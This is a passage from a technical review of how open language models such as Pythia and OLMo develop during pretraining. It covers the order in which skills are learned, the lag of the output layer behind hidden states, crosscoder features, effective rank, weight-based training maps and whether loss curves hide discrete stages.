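| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The smallest OLMo 2 model learned tasks in an order closer to Pythia-1.4B's than to that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with which its correlation was 0.72. This may partly reflect which tasks the models learned at all, because Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned in joint last place. Two weak models that fail the same hard tasks will therefore have similar rankings for much of the list. Training data seems to matter less. Amber learned mostly from ordinary text and its sister model Crystal from a mixture with much more code, but their orders had a correlation of 0.87.

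The agreement is much weaker when the threshold is a fraction of each model's own best score, dropping to about 0.08 for some pairs. The consistent order therefore applies to when models reach a useful level of skill, not to the shape of each learning curve.

The team also checked whether models learn a combined task only after its parts. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either part. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in 3 before both. If the order were random, the combined task would come last in about a third of cases, so 54 is well above chance, but that count includes ties, which are likely when checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. The 3 cases in which the combined task came before both parts all involved finding a first letter. They may be an artifact of the test, because the simple task asked for the first letter of a whole sentence, while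 the combined tasks asked for the first letter of a single word.

Skills with similar internal representations tend to develop along similar learning curves. Liu and colleagues predicted the curve of each combined task from the curves of tasks with similar representations, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The error grew considerably when they used only simple tasks. A developer might use this method to estimate progress on an untested skill, provided it had tested some closely related combinations.

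*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* reports that Pythia and OLMo 3 learned correct word forms well before their representations of words came close to their final state. By the end of training, both families gave the correct form about 30 times the probability of the incorrect one.

### Why the match with human reading peaks early

Unlike most skills, a model's ability to predict human reading times peaks early in training and then declines. People tend to read a word more slowly if it is harder to predict, so researchers measure this ability by how much the model's word probabilities improve a statistical prediction of reading times. In Pythia, it peaks at around 2 billion training tokens, which had suggested that this amount of text itself caused the peak.

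Aoyama and Wilcox tested that idea by training small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which affected when specialised attention heads formed. In some models the heads formed at about 64 million tokens. The best match generally moved with them, so it doesn't always occur at 2 billion tokens.

They then tried to stop the heads from forming by penalising two-layer models during training for attention between grammatically related words, or for the kind of attention that copies earlier text. At the end of training, models with the grammar penalty generally matched human reading better than an ordinary model. The copying penalty gave mixed results, and neither penalty fully removed the decline.

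A simpler explanation is that human reading times mostly reflect short word sequences. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, used eye-tracking data from 470 people and found that word frequency and bigrams matched reading times better than longer n-grams did. Pythia nearly always matched reading times best when its predictions were most like those of short n-grams, around step 1,000. On this account, the model gets worse at predicting reading times because it starts using more context than readers do in the quarter of a second they spend on a word.

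The evidence doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. Pythia has only one public checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, which is too few to tell whether the heads formed before the model moved away from n-grams. Aoyama and Wilcox also found the decline in models with one or two layers but not in a model with no attention layers. That result fits their account, but it fits the other equally well, because a model without attention can only predict from the current token and so never gets past bigrams.

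### Early directions for character traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for internal directions for malice, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 OLMo 3 checkpoints. At each one, they had the model continue text about a character who showed the trait and text about a character who showed the opposite. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The direction was the difference between the average internal activity in the two sets,

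*v* = *h̄*₊ − *h̄*₋.

To test a direction, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations during generation and measured how much more strongly the output showed the trait.

This first worked at about 0.22% of pretraining, but the traits developed at different rates. Malice was close to its full effect almost immediately, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Early directions also worked on the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the final pretraining directions was only about 0.3. That is still well above the similarity of two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, which is usually very close to zero.

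The date is best read as an upper limit, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text, and a direction could exist before then. The team got broadly similar results on Apertus, which has a different tokenizer and more multilingual data, but its first checkpoint comes too late in training to confirm the early date.

### Information that the output layer doesn't yet express

He and colleagues raise the main objection to dating skills by outputs, which is that every output passes through a layer that is still learning. The output layer has a row of weights, *w*, for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of that row with the final hidden state, *h*, the list of numbers that the rest of the model has computed from the text. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

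Δℓ = Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*.

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the output layer, and the third from both changing together. The logits alone are not enough to separate the three. For example, if *h* and *w* are single numbers, and *h* rises from 2 to 3 while *w* rises from 1 to 1.5, the logit rises from 2 to 4.5. Of that increase of 2.5, the hidden state contributes 1, the output layer 1, and the combination 0.5.

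To test the hidden state and the output layer separately, the team used tasks such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They recorded the model's answer, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct answer from the hidden state. They also combined the hidden state from one checkpoint with the output layers from others. The probe can find the correct answer even when the model gets it wrong. This could happen if, for example, singular and plural subjects differed only in the second number of the hidden state, while the output layer's rows for "is" and "are" differed only in the first.

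The table gives accuracy in percent, with 50% expected from guessing.

| Model and task | Probe, step 512 | Own output, step 512 | Best swapped layer, step 512 | Own output, step 2,000 | Own output, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B, simple agreement | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 100 | 22 | 39 | 55 | 79 |
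| 6.9B, reflexive pronouns | 63 | 48 | 48 | 90 | 99 |

At step 512, the hidden states encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, although the models still did no better than chance on simple agreement. Control probes that used only the words in the prompt, or random numbers, stayed near chance on simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B. Other tasks gave weaker evidence. Before any pretraining, probes already scored 86–89% on number comparisons, probably because they could recognise individual numbers, so a gap between probe and model accuracy on that task doesn't show that the model had learned to compare numbers. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", probe accuracy and model accuracy improved together.

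The agreement results don't show that the output layer alone caused the delay. Output layers from other intermediate checkpoints, swapped in at step 512, did no better than guessing on simple agreement. Before the model could choose correctly, its hidden states may also have had to change so that the information lay along a direction the output layer could use. The delay may also have been short, since the model's own accuracy on simple agreement had risen by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint.

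Swapping output layers between checkpoints on ordinary text gives more direct evidence that the output layer lags behind the hidden states. Pairing Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states with its step-1,000 output layer reduced loss by 1.50 nats across Wikipedia text in nine languages. But only 2.3% of that text was English, which makes up nearly all of Pythia's training data. On the English text, the same swap raised loss by 0.73 nats, and even the best swap reduced it by only 0.05 nats. The output layer therefore seems to lag much less on English than the nine-language average suggests.

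The delay overlaps with the reorganisation of Pythia's output layer between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of training. He and colleagues located this window by combining six measures of change in the layer's patterns, and it was distinguishable from chance in all three Pythia sizes they examined. The window was least certain in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where just over half of 400 resampled analyses selected it. The layer also became organised by meaning at about this time. By step 1,000, a probe could separate all 35 word categories tested in Pythia-160M, such as animal nouns.

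The best causal evidence comes from the four small models mentioned earlier, most of which differed only in the output layer's learning rate. The team compared a probe's predictions of how common the next token was with the model's own. The slower the output layer learned, the larger the early gap. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. In the slowest run, replacing the step-256 output layer with the one from step 512 reduced the loss at step 256 by 0.91 nats. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own output layer worked best.

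How fast the output layer learns can therefore affect when a model's outputs reflect what its hidden states contain. The effect may be smaller in large models, because the output layer holds only about 10% of the parameters in Pythia-1B, compared with about 42% in these 31-million-parameter models. The team also trained each small model only once.

### Which dates this changes

The objection applies mainly to Pythia dates based on outputs from before or during the reorganisation. These include the peaks in n-gram-like prediction and in the match with human reading, and the early rise in subject-verb agreement that Bayazit et al. found. He et al. also include earlier studies of when models acquire individual words and when they move from copying to translating. All of these dates remain valid for changes in behaviour, but the hidden states may have contained the relevant information earlier.

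The evidence on induction heads is stronger. Their score measures attention directly, so a slow output layer can't explain the score's sudden rise in Pythia.

Liu and colleagues' order of skills is also fairly reliable for Pythia, because the output layer finishes reorganising by 3.4 billion tokens and their checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. The order is less certain for OLMo 2, because the possible window between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (roughly 40 to 110 billion tokens) overlaps with several of their checkpoints if it is real. If every skill were delayed equally, the order would not change, but the difference between agreement and reflexive pronouns suggests that delays vary.

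The trait directions come from internal activity, but finding them requires coherent output, so an output layer that learns slowly could still delay when they are first found.

A reorganisation of the output layer is a real development and worth recording in stage detection, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the rest of the model. Running a probe and a few swaps around each early boundary would help a developer tell whether a change is in the output layer or the rest of the model.

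### What has been tested beyond Pythia

| Finding | Models tested | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions follow longer n-grams over time | Pythia, GPT-2, Mamba, RWKV | 12B |
| Similar order of simple skills | OLMo 2 and 3, Amber, Crystal, Pythia | 13B |
| Trait directions appear early | OLMo 3, Apertus | 8B |
| Match with human reading peaks and then falls | Pythia, small GPT-2 | 12B |
| Hidden states lead outputs on agreement | Pythia | 6.9B |
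| Output layer's learning rate changes the delay | Small Pythia-style models | 31M |

The n-gram result covers the widest range of architectures. Michaelov and colleagues trained a Pythia-style transformer alongside Mamba and RWKV, which lack a transformer's attention layers, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, the three architectures' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93. These models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so the result is weak evidence about later learning.

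Some evidence from outside Pythia also suggests that internal structure can form before a model uses it. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tracked how OLMo-2-7B represents questions about people mentioned in a text. At 5 billion tokens, the representation seemed to depend on which people the question named. It later came to depend on the order in which the text mentioned them, before the model could use that order to answer correctly. The delay could have arisen anywhere between the representation and the answer, so it doesn't show that OLMo 2's output layer was the cause.

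He et al. reported their agreement probes and swaps only for Pythia. OLMo-2-7B has public checkpoints at steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900, so researchers could repeat these tests on it without training another model.

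## What have open checkpoints shown about internal structure?

Dates based on a model's outputs depend partly on how quickly its output layer learns. Researchers can avoid this by measuring hidden states or weights directly. On the open suites, they have measured the overall shape of the hidden states, followed individual features from one checkpoint to the next, and tracked simple statistics of the weights over many runs. Most of the results come from Pythia, and many show a large change at around 2 to 4 billion tokens.

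### The shape of the hidden states

Suppose researchers run a model on thousands of text sequences and keep the final layer's hidden state for the last token of each. These vectors form a cloud, which may spread over many directions or stretch along only a few. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the cloud's variance along its *i*th direction, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

The effective rank is 4 when four directions each have a quarter of the variance, and about 2.6 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each.

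Spectral decay is how fast the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weaker ones. In language models, the variance along the *i*th direction is roughly proportional to *i*^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with α = 0.5 it has about a third. A higher α generally means a lower effective rank. Effective rank can't exceed the length of the hidden state, but α doesn't depend on that length, so α is more useful for comparing models of different widths.

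Li and colleagues studied representation geometry by computing both measures for Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They named the fall, rise and second fall in effective rank as follows.

| Phase | Effective rank | Timing | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | While the learning rate rises: to about 3B tokens in Pythia and 8B in OLMo-2-7B | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
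| Entropy-seeking | Rises two- to threefold | Until shortly after memorization of short phrases peaks | Predictions increasingly match phrase frequencies |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | The rest of the run in most models | Factual question answering improves sharply |

The first phase coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, and the token counts in the table are for the end of that warm-up. Li and colleagues mark the later boundary on their plots but don't give a token count for it. The sequence doesn't always end after three phases. Late in OLMo-2-7B's run, the effective rank seems to have risen and fallen again.

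To measure memorization, the team compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and looks up what followed it there. The memorization score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Although the ∞-gram model can match runs of any length, 72% of its matches were four tokens or fewer. The score rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the score levelled off.

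The relationship between effective rank and a model's capability changes during training, so effective rank alone does not show how capable a model is. In the five largest Pythia models, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, correlated negatively with effective rank (between −0.64 and −0.89). Yet SciQ accuracy improved in both of the later phases, while effective rank rose in one and fell in the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

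The name "compression-seeking" can also mislead, because the model still needs the weaker directions. When the team kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B's hidden states, SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about chance. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%. Any statistic based on only the strongest few directions would miss most of what the model uses for this task.

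Li and colleagues found similar phases in a simple linear network that sorts inputs into classes, much as a language model chooses among tokens. The network first separated the common classes, and its effective rank then rose as it became more confident about them. Later, it separated the rare classes by reusing directions that were already strong, and the effective rank fell. This last phase disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the network had about as many dimensions as classes, or when the team replaced the usual loss with squared error. The rise and fall in language models may therefore result from uneven token frequencies and limited model width, without any new mechanism forming. However, the network is much simpler than a transformer, and this explanation hasn't been shown to hold for language models.

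Another measure, the entropy of hidden states, gives partial support. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a study of how representations are organised, tracked this entropy in five 410-million-parameter Pythia models. It found a brief compression early in training and a clear trend towards compression late in training.

### Features followed across checkpoints

Effective rank shows that the hidden states have changed shape, but not what they represent. For that, researchers can use a sparse dictionary, which describes each hidden state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that tends to be active on one kind of text, such as plural nouns. If researchers fit a separate dictionary to every checkpoint, they then have to work out which features correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints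 at once:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the hidden state for each token at one layer.
2. Combine the hidden states from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature activations, most of which are zero.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's hidden state from that list, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint.
4. Adjust the crosscoder to reduce the rebuilding error, with a penalty for using many features or long direction vectors.

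For a token *x* and a checkpoint *t*, the rebuilt hidden state is

*â*ₜ(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢₜ + *b*ₜ,

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i*, *d*ᵢₜ is its direction at that checkpoint and *b*ₜ is a constant. The activation is the same for all checkpoints, but the direction can change. If a checkpoint doesn't represent plural nouns, the penalty shrinks the plural-noun vector for that checkpoint towards zero. The length of *d*ᵢₜ therefore serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present.

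In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. To test their measure, the length of a feature's vector, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature separately at each checkpoint. The classifiers made fewer errors when the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

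Some features existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. At that point, a typical feature's direction changed abruptly to one nearly at right angles to its earlier direction, and then rotated slowly. Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, although this partly reflects the choice of checkpoints. Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through training, but a feature that forms then and never disappears is present in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%.

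Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. In the first phase, the model's predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and the training loss approached the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues also estimated how much of the hidden state's space the features occupied, counting two features that share a direction as half a dimension each. The total fell and then rose around the transition between the two phases, as if space had been freed from the original features and then filled by new ones.

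The boundary between these phases is probably less clean than their names suggest. At step 512, He and colleagues could already reliably tell singular from plural subjects using a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states. Those states therefore held some grammatical information before most of the crosscoder's features had formed in the middle layer. The crosscoder's results would also omit any information that a sparse dictionary represents badly.

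More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around 2 to 10 billion tokens. Induction features, which respond when a token from earlier in the text occurs again, appeared mostly between 21 and 210 billion. Induction heads in the smaller Pythia models had formed much earlier, by 2.1 billion tokens, so induction has no single date. The gap may exist because a general copying mechanism forms before more specialised features, or because the rule used to identify these features was strict.

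The team estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of the most important features destroyed performance, and keeping only those features restored it.

### Which features matter for grammar, and when

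Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, in the 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual model. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens before fitting any crosscoder, by looking for jumps in grammar accuracy and changes in the similarity of middle-layer activity. The finding that subject-verb agreement emerged between 128 million and 4 billion tokens therefore comes from those two measurements. The crosscoders show what changed between the chosen checkpoints, but they can't confirm this timing.

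To find the features that mattered for agreement, the team estimated what would happen if they set each one to zero. They started from

*m* = log *P*(wrong verb) − log *P*(right verb),

which rises when the model gets worse at the task. A feature's indirect effect is the change in *m* after its removal. Its relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of that change divided by the total size of the changes at all the checkpoints. If removing a feature raises *m* by 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.3 at the second and 0.1 at the third, its relative effects are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table gives these values for four of Pythia-1B's features.

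| What the feature detects | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During pretraining, Pythia-1B shifted from relying more on features for particular tokens to relying more on features for whole grammatical categories. Accuracy was already above 90% at 4 billion tokens, when many of the features that mattered at the end of training had little effect, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this change.

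After 6 billion training tokens, BLOOM often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. By 341 billion, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared more of their most important features for number agreement than they had at 55 billion, although accuracy was about the same. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

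The relative effect doesn't show an effect's size or direction, both of which matter for monitoring. A feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none elsewhere scores 1, and a feature that helps early in training and does equal harm later gets the same score at both points. Researchers should therefore look at the original effects as well. Those effects are themselves gradient-based estimates, which Bayazit and colleagues note don't guarantee a causal relationship.

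Crosscoders also grow with the number of checkpoints, because each checkpoint needs its own weights. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model. A crosscoder for 32 checkpoints of the reference model would have about 430 billion weights, even at the lower ratio of features to dimensions that they used for Pythia-6.9B. The hidden states needed to train it would take up roughly 1.5 PB for the 800 million tokens of text they used. A frontier developer could train such a crosscoder, but only for one layer and a small selection of checkpoints.

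### Weight statistics across fifty runs

PolyPythias, a collection by van der Wal and colleagues, has ten training runs at each of five small model sizes, so researchers can test whether a change seen in one run happens again with different starting weights. The seeds change the composition of the batches as well as the starting weights.

The team summarised each run with a training map, which requires only the saved weights. For every checkpoint, they computed 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights, their variance and the largest singular value of each weight matrix (the most that the matrix can stretch a vector). They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a run as a sequence of hidden states, each with its own typical statistics and probabilities of moving to the other states. These states are categories of checkpoint, not a language model's hidden states. The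 training map is the sequence of states that the run passes through.

The team fixed the number of states at five so they could compare model sizes. A normal run went through all five in order, which gives four transitions. The table shows the average step of each transition, converted to billions of tokens, and leaves out the two outlier runs at 410 million parameters.

| Model size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
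|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 10 | 80 | 151 | 226 |
| 31M | 15 | 88 | 145 | 218 |
| 70M | 13 | 59 | 122 | 197 |
| 160M | 4 | 38 | 128 | 210 |
| 410M | 38 | 73 | 153 | 239 |

In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the transitions came at similar points in training for every seed. At 410 million, even with outliers excluded, the timing of the first transition varied by 47 billion tokens, which is more than the average number of tokens seen before it occurred. The paper's text says the second and third transitions came before step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens, but the step numbers it reports for them are much later.

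These transitions are weaker evidence of stages than their regularity suggests. A model with five states will tend to divide even a smooth drift in the weights into five pieces, and to divide similar drifts at similar points. All fifty runs also use the same learning-rate schedule, which could produce the same drift in each. Van der Wal and colleagues leave open whether the transitions correspond to the formation of any circuit.

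Behaviour was also mostly stable across seeds. Probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and named entities, began to improve at around 2 billion tokens and mostly levelled off at around 21 billion. Their accuracy followed almost the same course at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Individual answers were less consistent, so two runs can have nearly the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Agreement between seeds, measured with Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were all giving the same naive answers. It then settled at about 0.5.

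### The two runs that went wrong

Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were the only outliers in final accuracy and the only runs whose loss spiked. Their training maps became abnormal well before their scores did. Both runs entered the third state early and never reached the fourth. In the stable runs, the typical size and variance of the weights fell at the transition to the fourth state. The outliers instead jumped to the fifth state as their largest singular values grew, and later returned to earlier states as those values collapsed and performance dropped.

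This wasn't usable as an early warning. The team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run, to predict final accuracy from an incomplete training map. By then, a developer would have used most of the computation that an early warning is supposed to save.

Predictions from complete maps also need careful interpretation. For each model size, the team counted how many checkpoints a run spent in each state and used linear regression to predict final accuracy from those counts. The R² was 0.99 at 410 million parameters but only 0.03 at 160 million. With ten runs and four counts that can vary freely, counts unrelated to accuracy would give an R² of about 0.44 on average. The high value at 410 million mostly reflects the two bad runs, which differ greatly from the other eight.

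More usefully, maps carried over between model sizes. The team fitted hidden Markov models to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs and used them to assign states to the 410-million-parameter checkpoints. Each gave an R² of at least 0.96, while one fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs gave only 0.18. A developer might therefore learn from smaller models what a healthy run looks like, although this test again depends on the same two failures.

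### Do the dates agree?

The table compares the earliest changes these methods found in Pythia. It includes a result from *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), which measured how much the models' predictions changed between consecutive checkpoints, across five sizes and seven seeds.

| Measurement | Pythia models | Change | Tokens |
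|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar accuracy and similarity of activity | 1B | Accuracy rises from about 50% to over 90% | 0.13–4B |
| Crosscoder features | 160M, 6.9B | Most features start to form and directions turn | About 2B |
| Probes for language tasks | 14M–410M | Accuracy begins to rise | About 2B |
| Effective rank | 160M–12B | Stops falling and begins to rise | About 3B |
| Training maps | 14M–410M | First transition | 4–38B |
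| Change in predictions between checkpoints | Five sizes | Settles into a narrow range | About 21B |

The first four rows agree well, and the output layer's reorganisation, at 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, fits with them. Some of this agreement is real confirmation, because the measurements use different calculations on outputs, hidden states and weights, and the probe results hold for many seeds and data orders. Pythia therefore does change substantially at about this time, and the change is unlikely to be an accident of one run or a fault in one method.

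The agreement is much weaker evidence about exactly when the change happened or what caused it. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. A change at 1.2 billion tokens and another at 2 billion would both first appear in the checkpoint at 2.1 billion, so the methods can agree even if the changes happened at different times.

The runs also share a learning-rate schedule, which peaks at step 1,430, or 3.0 billion tokens. Li and colleagues' first phase coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, and how much van der Wal and colleagues' probes changed between checkpoints roughly followed the learning rate. The schedule could therefore have shifted the timing of all these changes together. Halving the warm-up in He and colleagues' small models didn't change when the output layer's patterns typically peaked, which is some evidence against this explanation.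 But that result comes from one run with widely spaced checkpoints, and it didn't test effective rank or crosscoder features.

The methods also measure connected parts of the same model. If the directions in the hidden states turn, the output layer has to adjust to them, and accuracy will probably change too. The dates in the first four rows are therefore best treated as several measurements of one reorganisation rather than four separate confirmations of a stage boundary.

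Findings about training beyond roughly the first 20 billion tokens show little agreement. Induction features appear over a tenfold range of token counts, important grammar features change while accuracy stays flat, and the later transitions in the training maps have no known counterpart in what the models can do.

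## Do large models still develop in distinct stages, and how can a stage be told from noise?

Some researchers expect large models to develop in a few stages that affect the whole model, as the 3-million-parameter model did. Others think a large model makes thousands of small transitions at different times, which average into a smooth curve. There is also evidence that some abilities come and go throughout training, so no fixed sequence can describe them. Each view could be right about a different part of training or a different kind of ability.

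### A few stages for the whole model

The best argument for model-wide stages is that a model's skills depend on shared components. Every prediction passes through the same hidden states and output layer, and one optimizer updates all the weights. If any of these reorganises, many skills should change together, however large the model is. Pythia seems to go through such a change at around 2 to 4 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues found the same fall, rise and second fall in effective rank in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

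The loss curve may also have a bend. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied six models with 14 to 472 million parameters and the first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion. On a plot of log loss against log training step, each curve looked like two straight lines, a steep one followed by a much flatter one. The lines met between steps 3,700 and 6,000 in all eight models, although the largest has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

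Their explanation is that the model reaches a point where improving some tokens makes others worse. They write the change in average loss between two checkpoints as

|Δ*L*| = *M*(1 − *D*),

where *M* is the average size of the change in a token's loss and *D* is the share of those changes that cancel out. During the slowdown, *M* fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The net change therefore fell from 0.375 to 0.025, a factor of 15, and cancellation accounts for a factor of 10.

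A curve fitted with one bend will always have a bend somewhere, so the fit alone is weak evidence of a stage. The rise in cancellation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the fit. The training recipe probably affects the timing, though. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo slowed down later than the 1-billion-parameter one, and Mircea and colleagues think this is because its learning rate took 5,000 steps to warm up instead of 2,000.

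*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tested larger models on a single type of question, comparisons such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the model's choice from which name had appeared more often in training so far, which came first in the question, and which country really is larger. They removed each feature in turn to see which mattered most to the prediction. In OLMo 2, the true answer began to matter more than the frequency and position shortcuts at around 1 trillion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model and 400 billion in the 32-billion-parameter one.

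At the 32-billion-parameter model's first checkpoint, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong, so the model was probably using frequency as a shortcut. But the phases varied between tasks, and one was missing in some tasks. They are stages in learning one kind of question rather than changes in the whole model at once.

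The order of the training data may affect how long stages last more than which stages occur. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining (2026)* used hidden Markov models, as van der Wal and colleagues did for their training maps. Models trained on differently ordered data passed through the same states but spent different amounts of time in them. This result has the same weakness as the training maps, because a hidden Markov model would divide even a smooth drift into states.

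### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

A model can learn suddenly even when its loss curve is smooth. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with those they can use most often. If the frequency with which these pieces are useful follows a power law, with a few useful very often and a great many only rarely, the total loss also follows a smooth power law.

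A worked sum shows when a step remains visible. Suppose skill *i* lowers the average loss by Δᵢ along an S-shaped curve centred on step τᵢ:

*L*(*t*) = *L*_final + Σᵢ Δᵢ [1 − σ((*t* − τᵢ)/*s*)], with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The width of a drop is the number of steps its middle 80% takes, which is 4.4*s*. The table uses a width of 1,000 steps and a total fall of 1 nat. When the midpoints are spread out, they cover 100,000 steps.

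| Equal skills | Midpoints | Fall in the 1,000 steps around step 50,000 | Fall in a typical 1,000 steps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All at step 50,000 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | Evenly spread | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 at step 50,000, the rest spread | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 10 at step 50,000, the rest spread | 0.0108 | 0.0100 |

In both of the last two rows, ten skills arrive together and equally suddenly. They produce an obvious step when they make up a tenth of everything the model learns, but almost none when they make up a thousandth. A group of skills that makes up a share *p* of the total improvement raises the rate of improvement at its midpoint by about 1.1 × *p* × (spread of midpoints ÷ width) times the background rate, which is 11 times in the third row and 0.11 times in the fourth. A large model that learns more skills should therefore have a smoother loss curve, even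 if it learns each skill as abruptly as a small model does.

Whether two stages can be told apart also depends on their spacing. Two equal drops produce two separate peaks in the rate of improvement only if their midpoints are more than 0.6 widths apart. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks (2025)* notes that discrete learning curves add up to a smooth power law only when there are many tasks. *Neural Quadratic Forms (2026)* describes a simplified model in which the steps can stay separate. A feature of strength ζ appears at a time proportional to (1/ζ) ln(1/ε), where ε is the size of the starting weights. If ε is 0.01, features of strength 1 and 0.5 appear at times 4.6 and 9.2. Reducing ε to 0.0001 moves them to 9.2 and 18.4, which doubles the gap.

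Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for these steps in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They tracked the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. The centre of the curve is the token's learning time. If every drop has roughly the same shape *g*, the rate at which the average loss falls at step *a* is

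Σ_τ (share of tokens with learning time τ) × *g*(*a* − τ).

This closely matched the measured rate. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest and tokens from code latest.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because step-like curves can add up to any steadily falling curve. Fitting the same type of curve to every token may also make the drops look more alike than they are. Better evidence comes from three runs with different random seeds, in which the loss on the same token fell at similar times, although the paper shows this only for selected examples. Wang and colleagues also trained a 290-million-parameter model with extra weight on text whose learning times were in the next part of the run, and its validation loss fell 11% faster. Learning times therefore seem useful for choosing data, whether or not each token is learned abruptly.

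### Breakthroughs hidden in smooth loss

A single token can depend on several skills, in which case even its own loss curve may be smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved. They first tested the method on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers:

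1. Every 200 steps, find the direction of steepest curvature that is perpendicular to those already chosen. This gave 50 directions.
2. Every 20 steps, estimate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token.
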